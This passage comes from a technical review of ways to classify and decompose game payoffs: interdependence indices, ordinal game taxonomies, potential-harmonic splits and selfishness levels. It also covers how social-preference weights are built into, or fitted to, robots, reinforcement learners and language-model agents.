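An agent in this Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 1 by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and its partner gains 3. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, neither action is better on average. Matching the partner's action adds 1 in Stag Hunt and subtracts 1 in Chicken.

Kelley, Holmes and colleagues (2003), in *Exploring the Geography of the Outcome Patterns*, point out that these kinds of control can combine to produce every possible two-by-two pattern. Their chapter is from *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations*, which analyses 21 everyday situations. Some involve almost only one kind of control. With own control alone, "we go our separate ways". With partner control alone, each person can help the other but not themselves, as when two people scratch each other's backs. Joint control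 alone can be harmonious or conflicting. In *Corresponding Mutual Joint Control* (2009 online edition), the atlas entry for the harmonious form, Kelley and colleagues describe friends who must turn up at the same restaurant and boys practising baseball, one of whom must pitch while the other bats. The boys must act differently, but their interests agree as fully as the friends' do. In the conflicting form, such as Matching Pennies, only one person wants the actions to match.

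The same parts can describe a robot's situation. In *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, Wagner and Arkin (2008) imagine a chemical spill with five hazards and two victims. A robot and a person each choose between rescuing and cleaning up. In one version, the robot receives 1 for rescuing and 5 for cleaning up, whatever the person does. If we treat rescuing as C, BC is −4 and the other parts are zero. In a second version, the victims must be cleaned before anyone can rescue them, so both agents receive nothing unless they choose the same task. The robot's BC and PC are then −2 each, and its JC is 3.

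Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, use the decomposition to define trust. (They write BC for the joint part, which is JC here.) In their example, a person decides whether to let a car drive itself. The person's payoffs are 50 for trusting a car that works, −100 for trusting one that fails, −50 for refusing one that would have worked and 30 for refusing one that would have failed. Divided by 100, the parts are −0.15 for the person's own choice, 0.35 for the car's behaviour and 1.15 for the combination. The person would do slightly better on average by driving, but it matters much more whether the decision to trust matches the car's reliability. Razin and Feigh conclude that a situation calls for trust when the partner and joint parts are both positive and larger in magnitude than the part for the person's own choice.

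They tested variables built from these parts on data from 116 students who played 240 games, 106 of which met their definition of trust. They report that these variables were the strongest predictors of the students' choices. In all of these games, however, a person who declined to trust received the same payoff whatever the partner did. This makes PC and JC equal, so the data cannot show whether distinguishing them helps.

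### Four indices

Kelley and Thibaut condensed the parts into two indices. An agent's interdependence index is the share of the variation in its payoffs that involves its partner:

(PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²)

This measure ranges from 0, when only the agent's own action matters, to 1, when the agent's own action makes no difference on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 9/10. For the robot at the chemical spill, it is 0 in the first version and 13/17, or about 0.76, in the second.

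The correspondence index measures how far outcomes that are good for one agent are also good for the other. With subscripts for the two agents, it is

2(BC₁PC₂ + PC₁BC₂ + JC₁JC₂) / (BC₁² + PC₁² + JC₁² + BC₂² + PC₂² + JC₂²)

The product BC₁PC₂ multiplies the effect of agent 1's action on its own payoff by the effect of that action on agent 2's payoff, so it is negative when the action helps one agent and hurts the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the index is 2(−3 − 3 + 0)/20 = −0.6. Stag Hunt and Chicken both give 2(0 + 0 + 1)/20 = 0.1. When both agents' payoffs have the same variance across the cells, the index equals the correlation coefficient between their payoffs.

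The correspondence index depends on the units when the two agents' payoffs vary by different amounts. In the earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the column agent's payoffs multiplied by ten, that agent's BC is −10 and its PC is 30. The index is then 2(−30 − 30)/1,010, or about −0.12, which suggests hardly any conflict, although each agent's interdependence is still 0.9 and the correlation between their payoffs is still −0.6. The index therefore needs a common unit, just as a total of the agents' payoffs does.

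Razin and Feigh deal with this by dividing each agent's payoffs by that agent's most extreme payoff. This restores −0.6 in the rescaled game, but the result now depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all of the row agent's payoffs in the original game doesn't change the agent's preferences. But its most extreme payoff rises from 4 to 14, so its parts shrink and the correspondence index moves to about −0.32. Using the correlation coefficient would avoid both problems, but it would ignore how much each agent has at stake.

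Wagner and Arkin added two indices, basis of control and symmetry. Basis of control ranges from −1, when agents influence each other mainly by exchanging favours, to +1, when they must coordinate. It compares the joint part with the other two and divides by the square of the sum of all payoffs in the table, so it too depends on the arbitrary zero point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is about −0.63, but adding 10 to every payoff reduces it to about −0.02. Symmetry compares the two agents' control over their own outcomes. It is 0 when they depend on each other equally and approaches −1 or +1 when only one depends on the other. Multiplying the column agent's payoffs by ten moves it from 0 to about 0.78, as if the column agent had become much more dependent than the row agent.

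All four indices have the same values for Stag Hunt and Chicken. The two games differ only in the sign of JC, which disappears because the formulas either square JC or multiply one agent's JC by the other's. Yet the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate in Stag Hunt and to defect in Chicken. A robot that chose its behaviour from these indices, as Wagner and Arkin propose, would need to check the matrix to tell which of the two games it was in.

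### Sorting games by the order of their payoffs

Game theorists have more often classified games by the order in which each agent ranks the outcomes. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) reviews these classifications. An agent can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two agents can rank them in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. Many of the resulting matrices describe the same game with its rows or columns in a different order. Counting each game only once leaves 144, and treating the two agents as interchangeable leaves 78, which Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published as a list in 1966. If agents may also be indifferent between outcomes, the number rises to 726.

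Rapoport and Guyer sorted their 78 games into ten categories. As *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) explains, they start from a game's "natural outcome", which they find as follows:

1. If both agents have a dominant action, both take it.
2. If only one agent has a dominant action, it takes that action and the other makes its best response.
3. If neither has one and only one cell is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other cell is better for both agents, that cell is the natural outcome.
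4. Otherwise, each agent chooses the action whose worst payoff is higher.

The category then depends on whether the natural outcome is an equilibrium, whether it gives both agents their highest payoff, and whether a dissatisfied agent could gain by switching or threatening to switch.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural outcome is mutual defection, an equilibrium that leaves both agents worse off than mutual cooperation would. It is the only one of the 78 games in its category. In Chicken, the natural outcome under step 4 is for both drivers to swerve, which is not an equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, the natural outcome under step 3 is mutual cooperation, which gives both agents their highest payoff. Stag Hunt is therefore classed as "absolutely stable", a category the taxonomy also calls games of no conflict. The label is misleading, because an agent that doubts its partner will cooperate has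 good reason to defect.

The taxonomy also leaves out the 648 games with ties. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* extends it to every two-by-two game by adding rules for ties and an eleventh category for games with no natural outcome. It then combines the extended taxonomy with a second classification, based on whether players' decisions could depend on how similarly they expect their opponents to choose. Those expectations are independent of the payoffs, so two pairs of players with identical matrices may still face different strategic problems.

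David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 games in a 12-by-12 grid, sometimes called a periodic table, that places games with similar properties near one another. They link two games when swapping two adjacent payoffs in one agent's ranking turns one game into the other. If both agents swap their two highest payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Stag Hunt, and if both swap their two lowest, it becomes Chicken. According to *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010), the grid also groups games by symmetry, number of dominant strategies and equilibria, and how closely the agents' interests align. The grid is helpful when the payoffs are only estimates. If an agent's two highest payoffs are nearly equal, a small error could reverse their order and change the game, and the grid shows which game it would become.

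The famous games are unusual in being symmetric, since only 12 of the 78 games are. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, find that among the possible games, unequal outcomes are a much more common problem than inefficient ones. In many games, dominant strategies lead to a single equilibrium in which one agent does better than the other. They mention relationships, such as supervisor and subordinate, where it would be strange to assume equal payoffs.

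Rankings stay the same however either agent's payoffs are rescaled, so they avoid the problem with the correspondence index. But they leave out the sizes of gains and losses. Suppose two Prisoner's Dilemmas both have T = 4 and S = 0. In one, R is 3.9 and P is 0.1, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 3.9. In the other, R is 2.1 and P is 1.9, so cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1.9 and raises its partner's by 2.1. Both have the same ranking, but correspondence is about −0.05 in the first and nearly −1 in the second. The ranking also doesn't determine whether 2R exceeds T + S, so some games that count as a Prisoner's Dilemma in an ordinal taxonomy don't meet the definition of a social dilemma given earlier.

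### The plane of fear and greed

Symmetric games can be plotted with fear, P − S, on one axis and greed, T − R, on the other, which keeps some information about the size of payoff differences. The Prisoner's Dilemma is at (1, 1), Stag Hunt at (1, −1) and Chicken at (−1, 1).

Bruns and Kimmich describe a game at the centre of this map, where fear and greed are both zero. Suppose two people can each wear a mask that protects only the other person. Each person's payoff depends entirely on what the other does, so R equals T and P equals S. This is the atlas's case of pure partner control (PC). If each person also has a slight preference about their own action, the ties break in one of four ways. Greed and fear together produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, greed alone produces Chicken, and fear alone produces Stag Hunt. With neither, the game becomes Concord, in which cooperation is dominant and gives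 both agents their best outcome. This common origin explains why PC is the largest part in all three example games.

Fear and greed contain the same information as two of Kelley and Thibaut's parts, since BC = −½(fear + greed) and JC = ½(fear − greed). The map therefore separates Stag Hunt from Chicken, which the four indices do not. But the map omits PC, so the altered Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which neither agent affects the other, is at (1, 1) like the original, even though it is no longer a dilemma.

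In 1969 Richard Harris proposed fixing this by dividing both coordinates by T − S, for games in which T is larger than S. If we set S to 0 and T to 1, fear is P and greed is 1 − R, so the two coordinates determine the whole game apart from its zero point and unit. The Prisoner's Dilemma is now at (0.25, 0.25), and the altered game is at (1, 1). The conditions for a social dilemma also become regions of the plane. R exceeds P where fear and greed add up to less than 1, and 2R exceeds T + S where greed is less than one half.

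Marris and colleagues map asymmetric games as well, by discarding more information. They remove everything that doesn't affect the equilibria, including the scale of each agent's payoffs and any bonus that depends only on the other agent's action. This leaves each agent's gain from switching actions against each of the partner's two actions. In a symmetric game, these gains are greed and fear. With scale removed, only the direction of each agent's pair of gains matters, and one angle describes it. Two angles, one per agent, therefore replace eight payoffs. Nearby games on the resulting map have similar incentives, and a game's position shows whether it has a dominant strategy, two equilibria or an endless cycle of best responses.

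If we record only which action is the best response and ignore how much better it is, the map reduces to 15 classes, which Peter Borm had found by a different method in 1987. Marris and colleagues argue that these classes capture every interesting strategic interaction in a two-by-two game. This is true only if "strategic" refers to what agents will do and not to how well they will fare. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Concord fall into the same class because both agents have a dominant action in each game, and renaming actions does not change a game's class. Stag Hunt and Chicken also share a class, because renaming one driver's actions in Chicken turns it from a game of mismatching into a game of matching.

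### Potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any game with a finite number of agents and actions into three games that add up to the original.

The starting point is the potential game, in which we can assign one number to each cell such that, whenever a single agent changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the number does. Any agent that improves its own payoff therefore also raises this shared number. The Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. If defecting always raises an agent's own payoff by 1, for example, we can assign 0 to mutual cooperation, 1 to each cell with one defector and 2 to mutual defection. Potential games always have an equilibrium without randomisation, because no agent can gain by switching alone from the cell with the highest number.

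To split a game, we first compute each agent's average payoff for every combination of the other agents' actions. These averages form the nonstrategic part, which no agent can affect by changing its own action. The remainder divides into a potential part and a harmonic part, in which improvements lead round in circles. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the split is:

| Part | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
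|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Harmonic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Nonstrategic | 3.5, 3.5 | 0.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the potential part alone, mutual defection is the best outcome for both agents. The whole dilemma comes from the nonstrategic part, which has no effect on the equilibria. Candogan and colleagues show that one can always change the nonstrategic part of a game so that its equilibria are exactly its Pareto-efficient outcomes. They describe the potential part as the agents' common interest and the harmonic part as their conflict, in the sense of conflict between incentives. By that standard the Prisoner's Dilemma contains no conflict, although its correspondence index is −0.6.

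In two-by-two games, the split closely matches Kelley and Thibaut's. The nonstrategic part consists of the average payoff and PC, and BC belongs to the potential part. The average of the two agents' JC values goes to the potential part, and half the difference between them goes to the harmonic part. The harmonic part is therefore zero when the two values are equal, as in every symmetric game, and JC is entirely harmonic when they are opposite, as in Matching Pennies. The atlas's distinction between corresponding and conflicting JC is therefore the same as the mathematicians' distinction between potential and harmonic games.

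Like correspondence, the split requires both agents' payoffs to be in the same unit. If we multiply one agent's payoffs in Stag Hunt by ten, the two values of JC become 1 and 10. Their average is 5.5 and half their difference is 4.5, so a game that had no harmonic part now has a large one, even though its equilibria haven't changed.

The harmonic part has a larger share of the dimensions in larger games. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs that can vary independently, and so eight dimensions, of which four belong to the nonstrategic part, three to the potential part and one to the harmonic part. With ten actions per player, there are 200 dimensions, split 20, 99 and 81 in the same order. Purely harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but they always have one in which every player chooses all actions with equal probability.

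### Choosing games for tests

One way to choose matrix games for testing artificial agents is to pick well-known ones, as Cobben and colleagues did when they built their scenarios around six. The results are easy to interpret, but the six are a small and mostly symmetric selection from the 78.

Filling the cells with random numbers avoids that bias but introduces another. If all payoffs come independently from the same continuous distribution, every ranking is equally likely. On average, one draw in 144 is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 11 in 12 are asymmetric games. In a quarter of the draws both agents have a dominant action, and in half, only one does. One draw in eight has two equilibria without randomisation, and one in eight has none. An agent's average score on such a sample would therefore depend mostly on games in which at least one side has an easy choice.

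A tester can use a map of interdependence to control the mixture of matrices in a test. For their simulated robot, Wagner and Arkin filled matrices with random numbers between 0 and 24 and computed each matrix's indices until they had 1,000 matrices in each of three regions: low interdependence, high interdependence with positive correspondence, and high interdependence with zero or negative correspondence. They could then compare decision rules region by region, although the two regions of high interdependence would still mix games like Stag Hunt with games like Chicken.

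Machine-learning researchers have used the newer maps mainly to simplify and describe games. Marris and colleagues report that work from 2022 used the same invariances to help neural networks compute equilibria, since a network need not learn separately about games that differ only in scale or in a bonus from the other agent's action. They also extend their two-by-two tools to larger games, producing pictures that characterize the interactions within them. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on the split by Candogan and colleagues to define a measure called potentialness, which is zero exactly when a game is harmonic, and uses it to study when learning settles. Several simple learning rules are known to reach an equilibrium in potential games but may never reach one in other games. A test set that varied potentialness could therefore separate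 failures caused by the learner from those caused by the difficulty of the game, provided all agents' payoffs were in comparable units.

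## How do agents' concerns for one another change the payoffs?

The measures so far start from the payoffs agents receive, but agents may not act on those payoffs alone. A designer can program a robot to value a person's outcome, and a person may care mostly about beating a rival. Interdependence theorists describe such cases with two matrices. The given matrix contains the payoffs the environment or the rules assign, and the effective matrix contains the payoffs an agent acts on after weighing the given ones by its concerns. Theorists call the step from the first to the second a transformation.

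### Five transformations

Wagner and Arkin list transformations that a robot can compute from any given matrix. Five of them turn the first agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma into the following effective payoffs.

| Transformation | The agent acts on | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | its own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | always defect |
| Altruism | its partner's payoff | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | always cooperate |
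| Cooperation | the sum of both payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | always cooperate |
| Competition | its own payoff minus its partner's | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | always defect |
| Fairness | the gap between them, counted as a loss | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | match the partner |

An agent that cares only about fairness is as content with 1 each as with 3 each, so it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

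An agent chooses according to its effective matrix but receives the payoffs in the given matrix. An altruist who meets an egoist in this game receives 0, and the egoist receives 4. Two competitors in the Stag Hunt both defect, because an agent that cooperates alone receives 3 less than the other. They get 1 each instead of the 4 each they would have got by cooperating, although neither greed nor distrust made them defect.

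### How much concern is enough?

Concern can also come in degrees. Suppose agent i acts on

Vᵢ = uᵢ + w·uⱼ

where uᵢ is its own given payoff, uⱼ is its partner's and w is the weight it puts on the partner. A weight of 0 is egoism, 1 is the cooperative transformation and −1 is the competitive one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets an effective payoff of 3 + 3w from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 4w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting. In both cases, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so cooperation is dominant once w exceeds 1/3. Concern changes the agent's choice through this effect on the partner's payoff, which a selfish agent ignores. In the altered version of the game in which neither agent affects the other, no weight would make cooperation worthwhile.

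The weight an agent places on the other's payoffs is meaningful only if both agents' payoffs are measured in the same unit. If we multiply the column agent's payoffs by ten, the row agent needs a weight of 1/30 to cooperate and the column agent needs 10/3.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use this kind of threshold to describe a whole game. They add α times the total payoff of all agents to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium without randomisation has the largest possible total. For a given cell, the threshold is an agent's gain from deviating divided by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, it is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness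 Level of Social Dilemmas*, give the formula (T − R)/(2R − T) for dilemmas with greed when S is 0.

The two scales are equivalent. Adding α times the total gives an agent's own payoff a weight of 1 + α and its partner's a weight of α, so w = α/(1 + α). A level of 1/2 therefore corresponds to a weight of 1/3.

The selfishness level requires only that one good equilibrium exist, and bad ones may remain. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter test. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and hands over the rest, and the self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is dominant. With two agents, each acts on s·uᵢ + (1 − s)·uⱼ, so w = (1 − s)/s. Applying both tests to the three standard games gives these values:

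| Game | Selfishness level | Weight at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | Weight above which cooperation is dominant | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

To meet the stricter test, agents need more concern for each other in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that cooperates with a defector in the Stag Hunt gives up 1 and raises its partner's payoff by only 2.

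Exchanging rewards uses the same arithmetic as concern, but it changes the given payoffs because the agents actually hand over part of what they earn. Willis and colleagues argue that exchanging rewards suits self-interested agents better than an inbuilt concern for others, which such agents might have no reason to adopt. The agents would still need some way to enforce the exchange, such as a legal contract.

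Adding agents can make cooperation easier or harder. Suppose each cooperator loses 1 and gives 3 to every other agent. By Apt and Schäfer's formula, the selfishness level falls from 1/2 with two agents to 1/11 with five, because each act of cooperation helps more agents. In a public goods game where agents contribute to a fund that is doubled and divided equally among them, the level rises from 0 with two agents to 0.6 with five, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in. In Matching Pennies the level is infinite, because the total payoff is the same in every cell and adding a multiple of it to each agent's payoff doesn't change the agents' incentives.

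### Estimating the threshold in Markov games

In a Markov game, agents choose whole policies, and the researcher starts without a payoff matrix. Roesch and colleagues propose a first way to extend the selfishness level to two-agent Markov games. They look for critical states, from which a cooperative and a defecting policy for each agent yield a social dilemma, and compute the selfishness level at each one. They take the highest of these as the level of the whole game. This is cautious, since a single state that permits gross exploitation sets the value for a game that may be harmless everywhere else. Their experiments do not test the definition directly. In two games with more than two agents, they set α by hand and found noticeably higher total reward at α = 100. This is equivalent to a weight of about 0.99, which is close to giving all agents the same reward.

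Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the threshold by training. They first train agents on their own rewards, adding one agent at a time, and then make the agents exchange a growing share of their rewards as training continues. The estimate is the largest share that agents can keep while their total reward is not statistically worse than the best total measured. The test is demanding because the agents start out selfishly trained and must unlearn behavior that previously earned them reward.

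In Commons Harvest, one of their three environments, apples grow back faster when more remain in a patch, and never if the patch is empty. Without any exchange, groups of two to four learners kept the patches alive in all five training runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, and its share of the later loss shrinks as the group grows. Such an estimate depends on the learning algorithm, because the game will look like a harder dilemma than it is if the learners fail to discover a cooperative policy that would have benefited them.

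### A robot that selects a transformation

Wagner and Arkin had a robot choose its transformation according to the situation. To find a rule, they tried nine transformations on their random matrices from the three regions of interdependence and correspondence, against a partner that always sought its own best outcome. They kept whichever transformation earned the robot most:

1. If the robot's interdependence is below 0.75, it maximises its own outcome.
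2. If interdependence is higher and correspondence is positive, it maximises the sum of both outcomes.
3. If interdependence is higher and correspondence is zero or negative, it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

The robot is no altruist under this rule. It adds in its partner's outcomes because doing so tends to raise its own.

They tested the rule in a simulation of the chemical spill, with 30 trials per condition. The first author steered the second robot on the person's behalf, always taking the option that was best for that side. When the two robots could work independently, the combined outcome was 532 with or without the rule. When both had to choose the same task to achieve anything, the combined outcome was 282 if the first robot used the rule and 173 if it always maximised its own outcome. The pair rescued 18 victims with the rule and 8 without it.

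An example shows where the gain comes from. In the dependent situation, cleaning up together is worth the number of hazards to the robot and half that to the person. Rescuing together is worth the number of victims to the person and half that to the robot. With four hazards and five victims, the person prefers rescuing (5 against 2) and a selfish robot prefers cleaning up (4 against 2.5), so they choose differently and both get nothing. The sum is higher for rescuing (7.5 against 6), so a robot that uses the rule joins the person. With five hazards and four victims, the person still prefers rescuing but the sum is higher for cleaning up, so both get nothing again. The robot would do better in such cases by predicting its partner's choice.

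A second test used 100 batches of 1,000 new random matrices. The robot earned 14,330 per batch with the rule, compared with 13,891 when it always maximised its own outcome, which was the best of the fixed alternatives. It would have earned 15,464 if it had known its partner's choice in advance, so the rule closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The rule helps most when the two agents need each other, and in many random matrices they do not.

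### Learners that prefer a certain division of rewards

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave reinforcement learners a Social Value Orientation, the psychologists' term for how a person prefers to divide outcomes between self and others. They express it as an angle. If an agent receives r and the other agents receive r̄ on average, the reward angle is

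θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns to maximise

U = r − λ·|θ* − θ|

where λ sets how much it loses by missing the target.

This formula differs from a weight on the partner's payoff because the angle ignores the size of the rewards, so 1 each and 3 each both give 45°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each 45° by which an agent misses its target lowers its payoff by k, and k is greater than 1, an agent with a 45° target will cooperate with a cooperator (getting 3 rather than 4 − k) but defect against a defector (getting 1 rather than −k). Its effective game is therefore a Stag Hunt. Cooperation is dominant for an agent with a 90° target, which gets 3 − k by cooperating rather than 4 − 2k by defecting if its partner cooperates, and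 0 rather than 1 − k if its partner defects.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play two Markov games. In HarvestPatch, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for good. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In some populations, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In the others, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the total reward per group for some of these populations, along with an equality score that is 1 when all agents receive the same reward.

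| Population | HarvestPatch: reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned more, but most of the reward went to a few of them. Even when all agents want the others to have the apples, some agents have to take them. Most of the altruists worked for the group, and a few specialised in collecting.

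McKee and colleagues connect this to Kelley and Thibaut's observation that when one person acts on a prosocial transformation, the other is often better off following their own given outcomes than adopting a similar transformation. For example, if two friends prefer different restaurants and each goes to the other's favourite, they spend the evening apart, whereas they meet if only one of them does this.

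The evidence that variety itself produced the gain is weaker in Cleanup. The experiment had no uniform population at 75°, so the winning population differed from the uniform altruists in its average as well as its spread. The mixed and uniform populations shared only one average, 45°, and there the mixed populations earned only slightly more total reward. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect like this in Cleanup. They also chose λ by testing values on altruistic populations, and different values might have suited the other populations better.

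The targets did shape individual behaviour. In one mixed population per game, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and cleaned more of the river.

### Inequity aversion, shared rewards and Social MDPs

Inequity aversion is another way to build fairness into a learner. In the version Willis and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper, an agent loses reward whenever it earns less than the group's average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this discourages cooperation, because it lowers only the payoff for cooperating alone. It can help when agents can punish one another, because an agent that has fallen behind a defector has a reason to punish it. If an agent also loses reward for being ahead, at a rate of more than 1/4 for each unit of its lead, exploiting a cooperator is worth less than 3, and the effective game becomes a Stag Hunt.

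Designers can also add a share of the group's average reward to each agent's own. According to Willis and colleagues, this has helped reinforcement learners reach the better equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. That result is expected from the table of thresholds, where a weight above 1/2 removes the worse equilibrium.

All of these methods assume that the agent can observe the others' rewards. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the one-agent counterpart of a Markov game. In a Social MDP, a robot's reward is the reward for its own physical goal plus a social term. The robot computes this term from the other robot's reward, which it estimates from how that robot moves. It cooperates by adding the estimated reward to its own and engages in conflict by subtracting it. The formulas for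 competition, coercion and exchange also depend on what the other robot seems to intend.

A robot's estimates of another robot's goals can be nested. A level-1 robot assumes that the other has only a physical goal, while a level-2 robot allows for social goals too. If a level-2 robot helps a robot that is helping it, it adds its partner's reward to its own payoff. That reward already includes the level-2 robot's payoff, so the level-2 robot acts on twice its own payoff plus its partner's. Its weight on its partner's payoff, relative to its own, is therefore 1/2, compared with 1 at level 1.

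Tejwani and colleagues generated 72 scenarios with two robots on a small grid and showed videos of them to 12 people, who recognised the intended interaction 82 per cent of the time. The Social MDP recognised it 73 per cent of the time, and the better of two earlier models 46 per cent. Competition was the hardest interaction to recognise for both people (62 per cent) and the Social MDP (47 per cent). The movements that competitive payoffs produce can look like another kind of interaction, even though the payoffs themselves are easy to write down.

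### A matrix of weights

With more than two agents, or with unequal concern, one weight is not enough. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, present 20 test environments that mix cooperation and competition, each with a matrix D of weights. Agent i's effective payoff is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ·πⱼ

where πᵢ is its given payoff and the sum runs over all other agents. One environment represents the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels. Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than the reverse.

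Pant and Yu stress that these weights represent structural dependence and not preference, but the formula doesn't fit that reading well. If Sony's profits depend on Samsung's factories, the profit matrix already includes this dependence in the way Samsung's actions affect Sony's payoff. Adding 0.86 of Samsung's profit to that payoff makes Sony act as if it valued Samsung's profit for its own sake. The weights also come from historical documents coded by hand rather than from choices the two firms made.

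The environments' most useful feature is that researchers can change the effective payoffs without changing the given ones. Agents can learn from their own payoffs, from payoffs weighted by D, or from the group's average. Pant and Yu compared algorithms that train each agent separately with algorithms that pool information during training. In 11 of the 20 environments, switching from agents' own payoffs to weighted ones changed which kind of algorithm did better. A claim that one algorithm is better at social dilemmas may therefore hold only when agents have a particular set of concerns for one another.

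### Weights fitted to language-model agents

One can ask which weight on another agent's payoff would explain a language-model agent's choices, even though nobody programs in such a weight. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two firms choose quantities to produce, x₁ and x₂, and firm 1 earns 15x₁ − x₁(x₁ + x₂). In equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produced 3.75, both would earn about 28.

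Yao and colleagues assume that an agent acts on its own payoff, plus θ times the other's payoff, minus a penalty of size γ for producing a different quantity from the other. Its best quantity then satisfies

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θ·x₂ − γ·(x₁ − x₂) = 0

Both agents began by producing 5, which implies θ = 0. In the second round one of them cut its output to 4, which gives θ = 0.4 if γ is 0. By the fifth round both produced 3.75, which gives θ = 1. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other raised its output to 5, and they fitted θ = 0 and γ = 1. As the game neared its end, the weight fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and to 0 in the last.

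These numbers summarise the agents' behaviour, but they are weak evidence of concern for one another. Each round gives one equation with two unknowns, so different values can fit the same behaviour. The response to overproduction, for example, fits θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 just as well. For the next round, Yao and colleagues report θ = 1 and γ = 0, which do not satisfy the equation at the quantities they give (3.75 and 2.5). Self-interest also explains the pattern over time more simply, since an agent that cares only about its own total earnings has reason to cooperate while cooperation may be returned, retaliate when it is not, and stop cooperating in the last round. In the other game Yao and colleagues studied, one prompt told the agents to establish cooperation and punish exploitation.

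### Can an effective matrix explain any choice?

Critics of interdependence theory complained that it ignored motives such as altruism. According to Wagner and Arkin, Kelley replied that a description of a person's outcomes can include these motives too. But if outcomes can include anything, we can construct an effective matrix to fit whatever an agent does by assigning 1 to the action it took and 0 to the others.

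Restricting the form of the transformation still leaves an agent's concern uncertain. An agent that cooperates once in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a weight of at least 1/3, and one that defects has a weight of at most 1/3, so every choice fits some weight. Even knowing the full effective matrix would not reveal how much the agents care about one another. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any game and any α, there is another game that turns into the first when agents add α times the total payoff to their own. For example, selfish agents in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma act on payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 (for R, S, T and P). Agents with α = 1/2 act on the same numbers if their given payoffs are 1.5, −1, 3 and 0.5. An observer must therefore learn the given matrix some other way before inferring any concern.

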